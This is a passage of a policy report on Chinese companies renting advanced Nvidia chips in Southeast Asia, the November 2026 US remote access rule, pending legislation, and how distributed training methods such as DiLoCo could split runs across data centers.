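Suppose a Chinese retailer rented 5,000 H100s from a Malaysian data center to train a shopping assistant. The chip supplier might notice a warning sign and ask questions, but if the answers showed an ordinary commercial project, the May guidance gave no clear reason to require a licence. The retailer could also have rented the chips in the United States, where the supplier would not have exported them. Because the control on model weights was unenforced, even training a closed model with more than 10^26 FLOP no longer triggered the special licence requirement.

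BIS claimed in 2026 that a 2023 rule had already covered some of these foreign rentals, but the National Law Review expected this to surprise many companies.

The guidance also reduced operators' incentive to investigate their customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, an operator that disclosed its customers and accepted inspections could have received hundreds of thousands of additional chips. After May 2025, taking these steps did not increase its allowance, and what it learned about a customer might oblige it to seek a licence or give up the contract. BIS could still punish an operator that deliberately ignored obvious signs, but only if it discovered that the operator had done so.

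## Chinese companies renting American chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies could rent advanced Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia with little apparent legal risk between May 2025, when BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and November 2026, when a new American rule on remote access took effect. INF Tech, an AI startup in Shanghai, did so in Indonesia under a contract that export lawyers considered legal. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of chips for data centers that appear to serve Chinese customers. American prosecutors are investigating whether it also helped send chips to China, which would be illegal.

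### INF Tech's chips in Jakarta

The Wall Street Journal revealed the INF Tech deal in an investigation published on 12 November 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *How a Chinese AI Company Worked Around U.S. Rules* (2025). Tom's Hardware's summary of the investigation, *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, reports that Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian server builder. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, bought 32 racks of servers from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack held 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, for a total of 2,304. Indosat bought the servers only after INF Tech, a customer Aivres had found, signed a contract. Indosat had them in place at its Jakarta site by October 2025.

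PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* reports that the servers arrived in China, which seems to be a mistake. It also cites the lawyers' view that the deal complied with American rules, which forbade sending Blackwell chips to China.

INF wanted the chips to train models for finance and scientific research. Each Blackwell chip in these racks has a peak 16-bit speed of about 2,500 teraFLOP/s, roughly 2.5 times that of an H100. At 40% utilisation, 2,304 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP, the cap in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, in about five days. Reaching 10^25 would take about 50 days, and 10^26 well over a year.

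The deal passed several checks. Nvidia said its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received the chips. Neither Indosat nor INF was on the Entity List, nor was Fudan University, where INF's founder heads the AI institute. Indosat's chief executive said that American and Chinese customers go through the same Indonesian regulation. INF said that it did no military research and followed American export controls. These checks covered who the companies were and whether the work was military, but none required anyone to ask how large a model INF would train.

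Aivres, which supplied the servers and found the Chinese customer for them, has ties to Inspur, a Chinese technology company that the United States put on the Entity List in March 2023. Inspur reportedly owns a third of Aivres's parent company. *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America’s best AI chips*, a New York Times investigation republished by The Indian Express, calls Aivres an Inspur subsidiary and reports that federal officials have begun looking into its business.

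Tom's Hardware probably overstates the Diffusion Rule's effect in claiming that the rule would have prevented the deal. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under Biden, told the Journal only that the rule would have let the government scrutinise the buyers. The order came to about 92 million TPP, more than three times what the rule would have let a company in Indonesia import in a year without a licence. BIS could therefore have asked Indosat who would use the chips, but it might still have approved the sale.

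### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023. Its new Malaysian subsidiary soon bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's most advanced products, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. The whole company bought more than $4.8 billion worth over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Business filings cited in HeadTopics' *US Scrutinizes Megaspeed Over Nvidia Chip Diversion and Alice Huang Spy Allegations* show its assets growing from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue from zero to $294 million.

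The evidence about Megaspeed's customers is indirect. The New York Times found that the company had sent chips to data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. Malaysian documents also show financial ties between a Megaspeed subsidiary and Alibaba, but those ties don't prove that Alibaba rented Megaspeed's chips.

Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, rents space in other companies' data centers. Those companies may never learn who uses the chips they house.

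The table lists the main steps in the inquiries. The dates for the American steps before November 2026 come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, which Mint reported in *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 over suspected transfer*.

| Date | Country | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | United States | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity |
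| May 2025 | United States | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | United States and Singapore | Officials from both countries inspect Megaspeed and interview Alice Huang, whom the American statement calls its chief executive; Nvidia stops selling to the company |
| October 2025 | Singapore | Police say they are investigating possible breaches of Singaporean law |
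| 16 November 2026 | United States | The two departments confirm a continuing criminal investigation and disclose no charges |
| 24 November 2026 | United States | The Commerce Department adds Megaspeed and six related entities to the Entity List |
| The next day | Singapore | The prime minister says the investigation continues, but that police had found no basis for prosecuting Huang |

The last Singaporean entry comes from The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. Much of the official activity came after press reports in autumn 2026 linked Huang to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her.

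Megaspeed's purchases are well documented, but no authority has shown publicly that its chips went to China. The most specific allegation comes from an unnamed Indonesian official quoted in The Straits Times' *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (2026). Indonesian police searched a Megaspeed site earlier in 2026 at the FBI's request and found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no chips. The official said investigators believed that much of the company's hardware had passed through Indonesia to China, possibly by private jet. The empty racks are consistent with that, but also with the chips having gone to another data center in the region.

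Megaspeed denies diverting chips. It hired an American law firm to count its chips and assess its compliance, but has not disclosed how many it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. In its Entity List decision, the government cited a "significant risk" of diversion, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. That is a lower standard than proof, so the decision doesn't settle whether Megaspeed diverted chips.

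The two governments also had trouble working together. Singapore said in November 2026 that it had received little information or assistance from American officials during its 2025 inquiry. The United States took about two years to move from suspecting Megaspeed to blacklisting it, enough time for seven 100-day training runs. The listing mainly stopped new supplies to the company and did not switch off the chips it already had.

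The case also shows that a customer file can easily be wrong. According to the filings, Alice Huang stopped being managing director in late 2023, but according to the American statement, she was running the company in June 2025. If the statement is right, a supplier that relied on the filings would have misidentified the person in charge.

### How much compute Chinese developers rent abroad

The largest reported rental involves ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) reports that ByteDance planned to use about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 chips, through a cloud company called Aolani. The hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion. At the speed and utilisation assumed for INF's chips, the chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month. The new American rules have since led some banks to stop lending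 for the project, and ByteDance may drop the deal, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

Trade records analysed by the New York Times show that Aivres shipped at least $5.6 billion of equipment to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. The equipment went to data centers and technology firms that serve Alibaba, ByteDance and other large Chinese companies. White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot AI used high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026).

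The best published estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. It projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's total AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. The new American rule could keep the 2027 share below that projection.

The number of chips is harder to estimate. The Aivres shipments included more than $3 billion of Blackwell computers and related equipment. At the prices in the INF and ByteDance deals, $3 billion would buy between 43,000 and 69,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 110,000 to 170,000 H100s. This estimate covers only one supplier, and some of the chips may serve customers outside China.

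An industry estimate in The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* suggests that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. If all of that half ran AI chips as efficiently as Colossus 2, it would hold about 810,000 H100-equivalents. This is a rough ceiling, because much of the capacity probably runs ordinary cloud services or older chips. A few hundred thousand H100-equivalents across Southeast Asia therefore seems a reasonable guess for late 2026. That is much less than OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025, but it could support several runs of 10^26 FLOP at once if enough of the chips were in the same places.

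### Why people considered renting lawful

American export controls mainly depended on where a chip went and who received it. Stephen Wu, the founder of an investment fund, told AFP that a chip could sit in the Malaysian state of Johor "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in". BIS's earlier advice on cloud services supported this view, and its May 2025 guidance did not clearly require a licence for ordinary commercial rentals.

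The law was less clear when a cloud provider bought chips for one particular Chinese customer. The New York Times notes that remote service could be unlawful if the cloud provider acted on behalf of a Chinese company. Indosat bought its servers after INF had agreed to rent them, so a strict regulator might have questioned whether Indosat was the real buyer. The lawyers the Journal consulted still considered the deal legal.

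Smuggling differs from renting because the chips themselves enter China, usually with the help of false paperwork or shell companies. Singapore has charged five people and six companies in a separate case involving 917 servers with restricted Nvidia hardware. The charges are for alleged offences under Singaporean law, because Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls.

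Smuggling may supply China with more compute than renting. An earlier Epoch AI report estimated that smuggled chips supply about a third of China's AI compute, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. A cloud company can cut off access to the chips it rents out, which nobody outside China can do with smuggled chips.

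A model trained on rented servers abroad can leave the country where it was trained. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers there and planned to take the finished model home.

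They carried the drives because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. Data carried in a suitcase doesn't appear in network records, so this would have weakened one of the checks that Egan and Heim proposed, which was to look for large flows of data between a customer's servers and a country of concern.

### Why host countries want the business

Data centers and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion (roughly US$30 billion), or 35%, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Foreign companies began building there after Singapore, short of resources, halted new data centers between 2019 and 2022, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia freezes new non-AI data centres over power and water concerns* (2026). Malaysia has since stopped accepting applications for data centers unrelated to AI, so it now depends more on the customers that American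 rules affect most.

American companies also invest heavily in Malaysia. Google alone plans to spend $15 billion there, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050* (2026). The government therefore has reasons to keep both American suppliers and Chinese customers. The bank CIMB estimated that, in the worst case, the new American restrictions could reduce Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The second finance minister said Malaysia would comply with the rules, according to the same article.

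Indonesia wants a similar role. Indosat, INF's provider, plans a gigawatt of Nvidia capacity for customers across Asia and the Pacific, with about 200 megawatts due in the first half of 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indosat launches Zankore by Indosat to serve Asia-Pacific’s AI demand* (2026). Indonesia's digital minister supports the project and has said the country could serve the wider region.

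### What Malaysia requires of data centers

Companies can bring AI chips into Malaysia without a licence. Since July 2025 they have needed a permit to send high-performance American AI chips out of the country or through it, and the trade ministry says it has never given Speedmatrix one. In November 2026 the ministry was checking with customs whether Speedmatrix's chips had left anyway. A day earlier, the trade minister had said he could see no law that would allow an investigation of Speedmatrix if it had bought chips for its own use in data centers, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

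Malaysia does not yet require data centers to say who uses their chips. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025) reported in June 2025 that the government was checking press reports of Chinese companies training models there. Seventeen months later, the trade ministry still had no details from operators about their Chinese customers, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). An analyst quoted in the article found this understandable because most operators had signed confidentiality agreements and landlords often knew little about the final users.

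On 12 November 2026 the minister announced that data centers would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The duty will cover only chips subject to American export controls. The government also wants to know each site's operator and location, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). The ministry has begun gathering customer information, but Parliament is not expected to receive the data center bill until 2027.

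Comparing chip imports with power use would help catch smuggling. If a company had imported 2,304 Blackwell chips and its site used hardly any electricity, an inspector would have a good reason to visit. Power use can't give an exact count, because a chip's power draw depends on its model and workload. The figures also wouldn't distinguish training from inference. The duty leaves out chips that the United States doesn't control, so a Malaysian authority enforcing a training cap would miss any run on Chinese hardware.

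### How a training cap would leak

A cloud provider must obey the laws that apply to it, but it has little reason to enforce another country's limits on a paying customer. If the United States capped training runs at 10^25 FLOP and Indonesia didn't, Indosat could let INF train above the cap unless American law also applied to Indosat. Neither company would have to use a false name or a shell company, or disguise the workload. Indosat could know who INF was and how much compute it had used, and still have no duty to report the training run.

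Developers already choose where to sign contracts partly by how much scrutiny they expect. The company whose engineers carried the hard drives had first rented from the same Malaysian data center through a Singaporean subsidiary. When Nvidia and its vendors began stricter audits of who was using the chips, the data center asked the company to switch to a Malaysian entity, which they thought might attract less scrutiny. The switch changed the name on the contract but not the customer or the machines, so a rule that applied only to the contracting company would be easy to avoid this way.

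Moving a training run to another country is harder than registering a company there, because the developer needs a data center with enough chips. A single site the size of ByteDance's planned one would be enough to exceed a cap of 10^26 FLOP, so the cap would need to cover every country with a site that large. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, INF's 32 racks would be enough to exceed it, and far more countries have room for those. Host countries compete for data centers, so a country that stayed outside an agreement on the cap could attract customers from those that joined.

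Governments could close much of this gap without waiting for every host country to pass a training law. The United States could attach conditions to chip sales, as it did in the Diffusion Rule. That would give it some influence over Indosat or Aolani even when Indonesian or Malaysian law allows the rental. However, such conditions depend on the provider's honesty. Indosat could probably have reported INF's training if a rule had required it, but if the allegations against Megaspeed are true, Megaspeed was helping to break the law while it was responsible for checking its customers.

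## The remote access rule of November 2026

Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required companies to get an American licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data center that rents more than about 758 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies. Of the American rules that have taken effect, it comes closest to making cloud providers enforce a limit on computing. But it limits how many chips a customer can use at once, not the size of a training run, and it does not restrict American developers.

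The remote access rule is an interim final rule, which means that BIS put it into force before taking comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale took that wording as a sign that parts of the government had disagreed about issuing the rule.

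The rule may affect a large amount of computing. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a think tank brief that predates the rule, cites reports that China could be using 670,000 H100-equivalents remotely. That would increase its total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60%, making remote chips more than a third of the new total. The Institute for Progress projects a much smaller share, with rented chips supplying a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026.

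### What needs a licence

The threshold is 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the chips' performance ratings. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s would exceed it, as would 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or five racks of 72 B200s each. INF Tech's 32 racks in Jakarta had about 92 million TPP, nearly eight times the threshold.

TPP suits this purpose because an H100 has about the same rating whether it runs 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. An operator can tell whether it is over the threshold from a list of chips and customers, without knowing how anyone uses the chips.

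The rule covers computing supplied to companies based in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. A company is based where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. The rule therefore covers a Singaporean subsidiary of a Shanghai company, wherever the subsidiary signs the contract.

According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule's introduction extends the requirement to indirect access, in which customers from other countries train models for a Chinese company, take part in such training or provide that company with models. A data center operator may therefore have to ask a Singaporean startup with no Chinese owners who will receive its models.

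The threshold seems to apply to the total that a data center supplies to all covered companies, not to each of them separately. Two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 H100s each would together take the data center over the limit.

An operator can't avoid the rule by spreading a customer's chips over several of its own buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Sites are linked if their networks let them share work and operate as one pool, and a digital connection is enough. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to covered companies from the rest. How the rule applies is less clear when a customer rents 700 H100s from each of two unrelated operators and joins them with its own software. Neither operator has linked its data center to the other's, and each may be unaware of the other's contract.

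Even so, splitting a large cluster this way would be laborious. A Chinese developer that wanted 29,000 H100s would need 39 unlinked data centers, each just under the threshold and with no other covered customers.

### When the use changes after the sale

Suppose a Japanese cloud company buys 2,000 H100s for Japanese customers, and a year later rents 800 of them to a developer in Beijing. The chips don't move, and the American seller may not know about the rental. BIS treats the change of customer as a "transfer (in-country)", an existing category in export law for changes within a foreign country, so the cloud company needs a licence before the developer starts using the chips.

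The duty falls on whoever possesses or is responsible for the hardware, even if someone else imported it. WilmerHale notes that there is no exception for data centers that American companies run abroad, so Microsoft would need a licence for the same rental in Japan. The rule also applies to American chips inside a foreign-made server, although export law often disregards a small American share of a foreign product.

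Above the threshold, BIS will decide each licence application on its merits, so a Chinese company could still lawfully train a large model on rented chips if BIS approved.

### The exception for recommender systems

No licence is needed if a data center supplies computing only for a "commercial recommender system" and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content. A system that only chooses which shoes an online shop shows a customer qualifies. A system that writes new text or makes new images doesn't, so the Chinese retailer in the earlier example, with 5,000 H100s for a shopping assistant, would probably need a licence.

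BIS explains that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security. That is true of the software, but a cluster used to rank videos could be switched to training a language model the same day. The provider would have to detect the switch by classifying workloads, a method that remains unproven on real customers. The reports at least give BIS a list of large clusters to ask about. The exception should be most valuable to companies such as ByteDance, which needs a lot of computing to recommend videos and also develops AI models.

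### Ninety days for existing arrangements

Data centers already supplying a "significant" amount of computing to covered companies must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, or "face future export restrictions". An application still pending with BIS on that date doesn't meet the requirement, and BIS was short of staff before it took on this work.

WilmerHale found two gaps in this part of the rule. BIS doesn't define "significant" here, though it appears to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and it doesn't identify which prohibition the existing arrangements would breach without a licence. The threatened penalty also concerns future purchases, so it will worry an operator that plans to expand. An operator that already has all the chips it wants could finish serving its Chinese customer and accept the consequences.

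Ninety days is also long enough for a substantial training run, since INF's chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 50.

### Five countries and a third route

Sellers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion unusually high in those countries and can add more countries to the list. American companies and their subsidiaries can still receive chips there without a licence if the supplier reports every month. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, and the type and number of chips.

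Indosat, INF's provider, therefore needs a licence for two separate reasons, where it operates and whom it serves. BIS also says that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions or tighter limits on chip sales.

The rule also makes it harder for Chinese companies to have their own advanced chip designs manufactured abroad. Without that change, a developer that lost access to rented chips might have replaced them with chips no American seller had handled.

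### How the checks pass down the supply chain

BIS expects a seller of chips or servers to obtain information about the "know your customer" checks done by the data center that buys them, and to be able to show that information to the government. The checks must cover whether any of the data center's customers is under the "direct or indirect ownership or control" of people or companies in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

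Suppose a Finnish cloud company orders 1,000 H100s from a server maker in California. The server maker asks who already rents from the Finnish company and who will use the new machines. The Finnish company names, among others, a Singaporean startup with 500 H100s, and the Finnish company's file shows that the startup's parent is in Shanghai. Those 500 count towards the threshold. The sale can go ahead without a licence if other covered customers will receive fewer than 258 of the new chips and nothing else in the file suggests Chinese control.

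If the Finnish company refuses to answer, or can't, BIS will presume that the server maker knows the chips are meant for a forbidden use. The server maker then has to resolve the doubt, obtain a licence or give up the sale. Most Malaysian operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their customers, according to an analyst quoted in the previous section. Such an agreement used to be a reason not to ask, but an operator could now lose its next shipment because of one.

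Sellers that ship without a licence must also warn the recipient that it will need one if it later starts supplying covered companies above the threshold. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the notice must identify whoever uses or transfers the chips for that purpose as the party that has to apply. An operator that has received the notice would find it hard to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

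BIS included control as well as ownership so that companies couldn't avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs". Megaspeed, which split off from a Chinese gaming company, is an obvious example of the problem. But control is harder to document than ownership. A company registry may list shareholders, though the list may be unverified, and it won't show whether a supposedly independent founder takes instructions from a former employer.

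A rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) had already set conditions for licences to sell some chips to China. Buyers had to screen customers who would use the chips remotely, and licence applicants had to list remote users linked to China, Russia and six other places. The November rule applies similar checks to sales almost anywhere in the world.

Using the seller in this way helps because American officials can't easily inspect a data center in another country, but they can punish the American company that sells it the chips it needs. This works less well when the data center is dishonest, because a false customer list will look much like a true one. The seller also has little reason to investigate a file that seems complete, since it earns money only if the sale goes through. BIS would need to check some of the files itself.

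### How a capacity limit differs from a training cap

At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second, or about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP over a year (31.5 million seconds). A customer at the rule's threshold could therefore train one model a year just below the EU's 10^25 notification threshold. The same customer would need about 39 days to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, and more than ten years to reach 10^26. Using 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would halve these times.

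The November rule is based on the number of chips available, however long the customer keeps them, while a training cap would be based on the total compute in a run. The table compares the two measures for four rentals outside the United States, assuming that the customer uses all the chips for one training run.

| Customer and rental | Compute at 40% utilisation (FLOP) | Over the November threshold? | Over a cap of 10^25 FLOP? |
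|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese company, 700 H100s for two years | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Chinese company, 5,000 H100s for ten days | 1.7 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Chinese company, 29,000 H100s for 100 days | 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| American company, 29,000 H100s for 100 days | 10^26 | Doesn't apply | Yes |

The first customer trains a model ten times larger than the second customer's, yet only the second needs a licence. Few developers would want to spend two years on a single run, because better chips and methods would make the run outdated before it finished. A capacity limit therefore discourages large runs by making them slow, but it is much more effective against runs of 10^26 FLOP than against runs of 10^24 FLOP, which fit comfortably under the threshold.

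A limit on capacity has advantages for whoever enforces it. The provider knows the number of chips before the customer starts, so it can refuse a contract instead of interrupting a job. It doesn't have to estimate utilisation or distinguish training from inference, except when a customer claims the recommender exception. Customers gain nothing by saving a half-trained model and resuming under another account, because every month's capacity has to be legal anyway. However, the rule also applies to many customers who aren't training anything. A Chinese bank that rented 800 H100s to answer its customers' questions would be over the threshold.

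Governments could use both. Scher and colleagues similarly propose requiring registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and separately banning training runs above a set size.

### Rentals the rule doesn't reach

A Chinese company can still rent 29,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the November rule, so it now faces stricter limits in Malaysia than in the United States. The rule requires a licence for exports and for changes of use in foreign countries, and the National Law Review points out that a chip that stays in the United States has not been exported.

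That makes some sense, because American authorities can reach a provider in Virginia much more easily than one in Johor. But they don't currently require such a provider to check foreign customers' identities, because the January 2024 proposal never became final. A foreign customer could also take its finished model home, since the November rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights.

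The other limit is that the rule depends on where the customer is based. OpenAI or a French developer could rent any number of chips in Japan and train a model of any size without reaching the threshold, provided it wasn't working for or supplying a covered company. A provider that fully complies might therefore host the largest training run in the world and have nothing to report. A government that wanted a training cap could reuse the customer files and chip counts, but it would have to drop the nationality test and find a way to add up compute over time.

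### Whether renting compute is an export

American export law controls commodities, software and technology. A customer who rents a chip uses it remotely and receives none of these. For that reason, BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity was outside its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS wrote in the 2009 advice, as quoted by WilmerHale, that "the service provider is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology". BIS also considered software on an American server to be outside the regulations, as long as foreign users could run it but not download it.

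The November rule is nominally consistent with this position, because it requires a licence for the chips and treats the later rental as the use that makes a licence necessary. BIS has controlled exports by their intended use before, including in its May 2025 guidance on AI training, so its case looks reasonably strong for new sales. It looks weaker when the chips are already in a foreign data center and only the renter changes, because BIS is then in substance regulating the service it used to say it couldn't regulate. WilmerHale doubts that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS's main source of authority here, clearly supports every part of the rule.

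BIS has also changed how it reads an earlier rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the controls on advanced chips, including chips sent to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. Most companies seem to have thought this covered chips that a Chinese company would receive. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), BIS confirmed in June 2026 that the older licence requirement for such companies still applied worldwide, despite its decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule.

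In November BIS went further, maintaining that "for an entity" has always included cases in which a Chinese company bought the chips indirectly or remotely used more than half of a data center's total compute. It told companies to report themselves if they had broken the requirement. On this reading, some rentals that lawyers had considered legal in 2025 were violations from the start.

INF's rental could be one of them, depending on what counts as the data center. INF may well have been the main user of the 32 racks that Indosat bought after INF had signed, but its share of everything Indosat runs at the site might be under half. BIS needed a new threshold because the older test also depended on the size of the data center. A Chinese company could rent 40% of an enormous data center and pass, however many chips that was.

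The National Law Review mocks the claim that the prohibition had existed all along, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. Their scepticism seems fair, because for three years after the 2023 rule, BIS's published advice gave companies good reason to think renting was allowed, and BIS could have corrected them at any time. Penalising companies for past rentals would be much harder to justify than requiring licences from now on.

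### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could settle most of the argument by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the 2018 law to give BIS clear authority over remote use of controlled items. BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra power, and an opponent in court would certainly point that out.

The House of Representatives and the Senate have worked on different versions. The House passed H.R. 2683, a broad version that appears to cover finished software used online as well as rented machines. The Senate's S. 3519 covers only infrastructure as a service, and only for customers connected with China, Hong Kong, Macau, Russia, Iran or North Korea. As IAPS describes it, the Senate text applies wherever the chips are, so BIS could presumably have used it for data centers inside the United States too.

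IAPS considers the Senate version too narrow. A Chinese developer that couldn't rent bare machines could still train a model through a managed service, in which the cloud company runs the machines and much of the software and the customer supplies data and settings. IAPS recommends adding managed services to the bill. This seems right for a limit on training, because the chips do the same arithmetic in either case.

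The House text is broader than a training limit requires, since it could let BIS control who may send questions to an American AI model. This issue came up in 2026, when the Commerce Secretary wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut down access to the models, although it was unclear whether using a model remotely, without receiving its weights, counts as an export. IAPS argues that a law addressing this directly might be better than relying on powers designed for other purposes.

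By 18 November 2026 the Act had passed the House but had not become law, according to WilmerHale. IAPS had addressed its recommendations to the Senate committee responsible for S. 3519. If the two chambers don't agree on a text before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. Until Congress enacts the bill, BIS has to defend its rule under the 2018 law.

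### The first weeks

Companies reacted quickly. CNA reported that Nvidia had halted chip shipments to Southeast Asia. This halt and the banks' retreat from ByteDance's project in Malaysia both came well before any penalty, which suggests that suppliers and lenders will often stop when they are unsure what the law allows. A supplier that isn't sure about a customer can lose a lawful sale by refusing but risks prosecution by going ahead, so suppliers may be more cautious than BIS intended.

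Law firms mostly told clients to check their customer records and prepare for questions. Holland & Knight expected a significant compliance burden across the industry and thought enforcement inquiries were possible. Morrison Foerster suggested that companies use the comment period to challenge the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers.

BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List in the same weeks, but not for breaching the new rule. The deadline for existing rentals is in February. An earlier test may come from BIS's request for companies to report their own past violations. A company that reports a rental accepts BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule and gives BIS evidence against itself. If it doesn't report, it is relying on BIS not finding the rental or on a court ruling that it was legal.

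## Training one model across separate data centers: DiLoCo and INTELLECT-1

The November rule adds up the chips in one operator's "linked data centers", but it is unclear how it applies to a customer that rents from two unrelated companies and joins their chips with its own software. This arrangement used to offer little benefit, because chips training the same model had to be close together. Since 2023 researchers have published methods for training one model in several data centers over ordinary internet connections. The best known is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training). In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect used it to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on three continents. If developers can do the same with much larger models, a provider might host only part of a forbidden training run, and that part might look like a small customer's work.

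### Why training normally happens in one place

Developers usually give each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different part of each batch of data. Each group calculates how the weights should change, and the groups average the results before the next step so that the copies stay identical. In a large run this happens several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

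The groups have to send a number for every weight, which comes to 40 gigabytes for 10 billion weights at four bytes each. The fastest links inside a data center carry 3.2 terabits per second and could move that in a tenth of a second. An internet connection of one gigabit per second would need more than five minutes. The machines training INTELLECT-1 took about 23 seconds to compute one step, based on the timings in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024). If they had exchanged 40 gigabytes over a one-gigabit connection after every step, they would have spent more than 90% of their time waiting.

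Moving data also limits how large a training run can get inside a single data center. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 200 times the highest threshold in any of the laws described so far, so this limit won't by itself keep runs below those thresholds.

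### How DiLoCo works

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that sites could exchange updates far less often. The method that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) describe in *DiLoCo* has six steps:

1. Every site receives the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy separately for a fixed number of steps, called H. The original experiments mostly used 500.
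3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, which shows how far its copy has moved.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them.
5. A second procedure, the outer update, uses the average to change the shared model.
6. Every site receives the new shared model, and the process repeats.

In its simplest form, the outer update is:

**new weights = old weights − step size × average difference**

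Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and four sites move it to 0.52, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.58. The average difference, old minus new, is −0.05, so with a step size of 1 the new weight is 0.55, the average of the four. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging worked poorly. They used a step size of 0.7 and added momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

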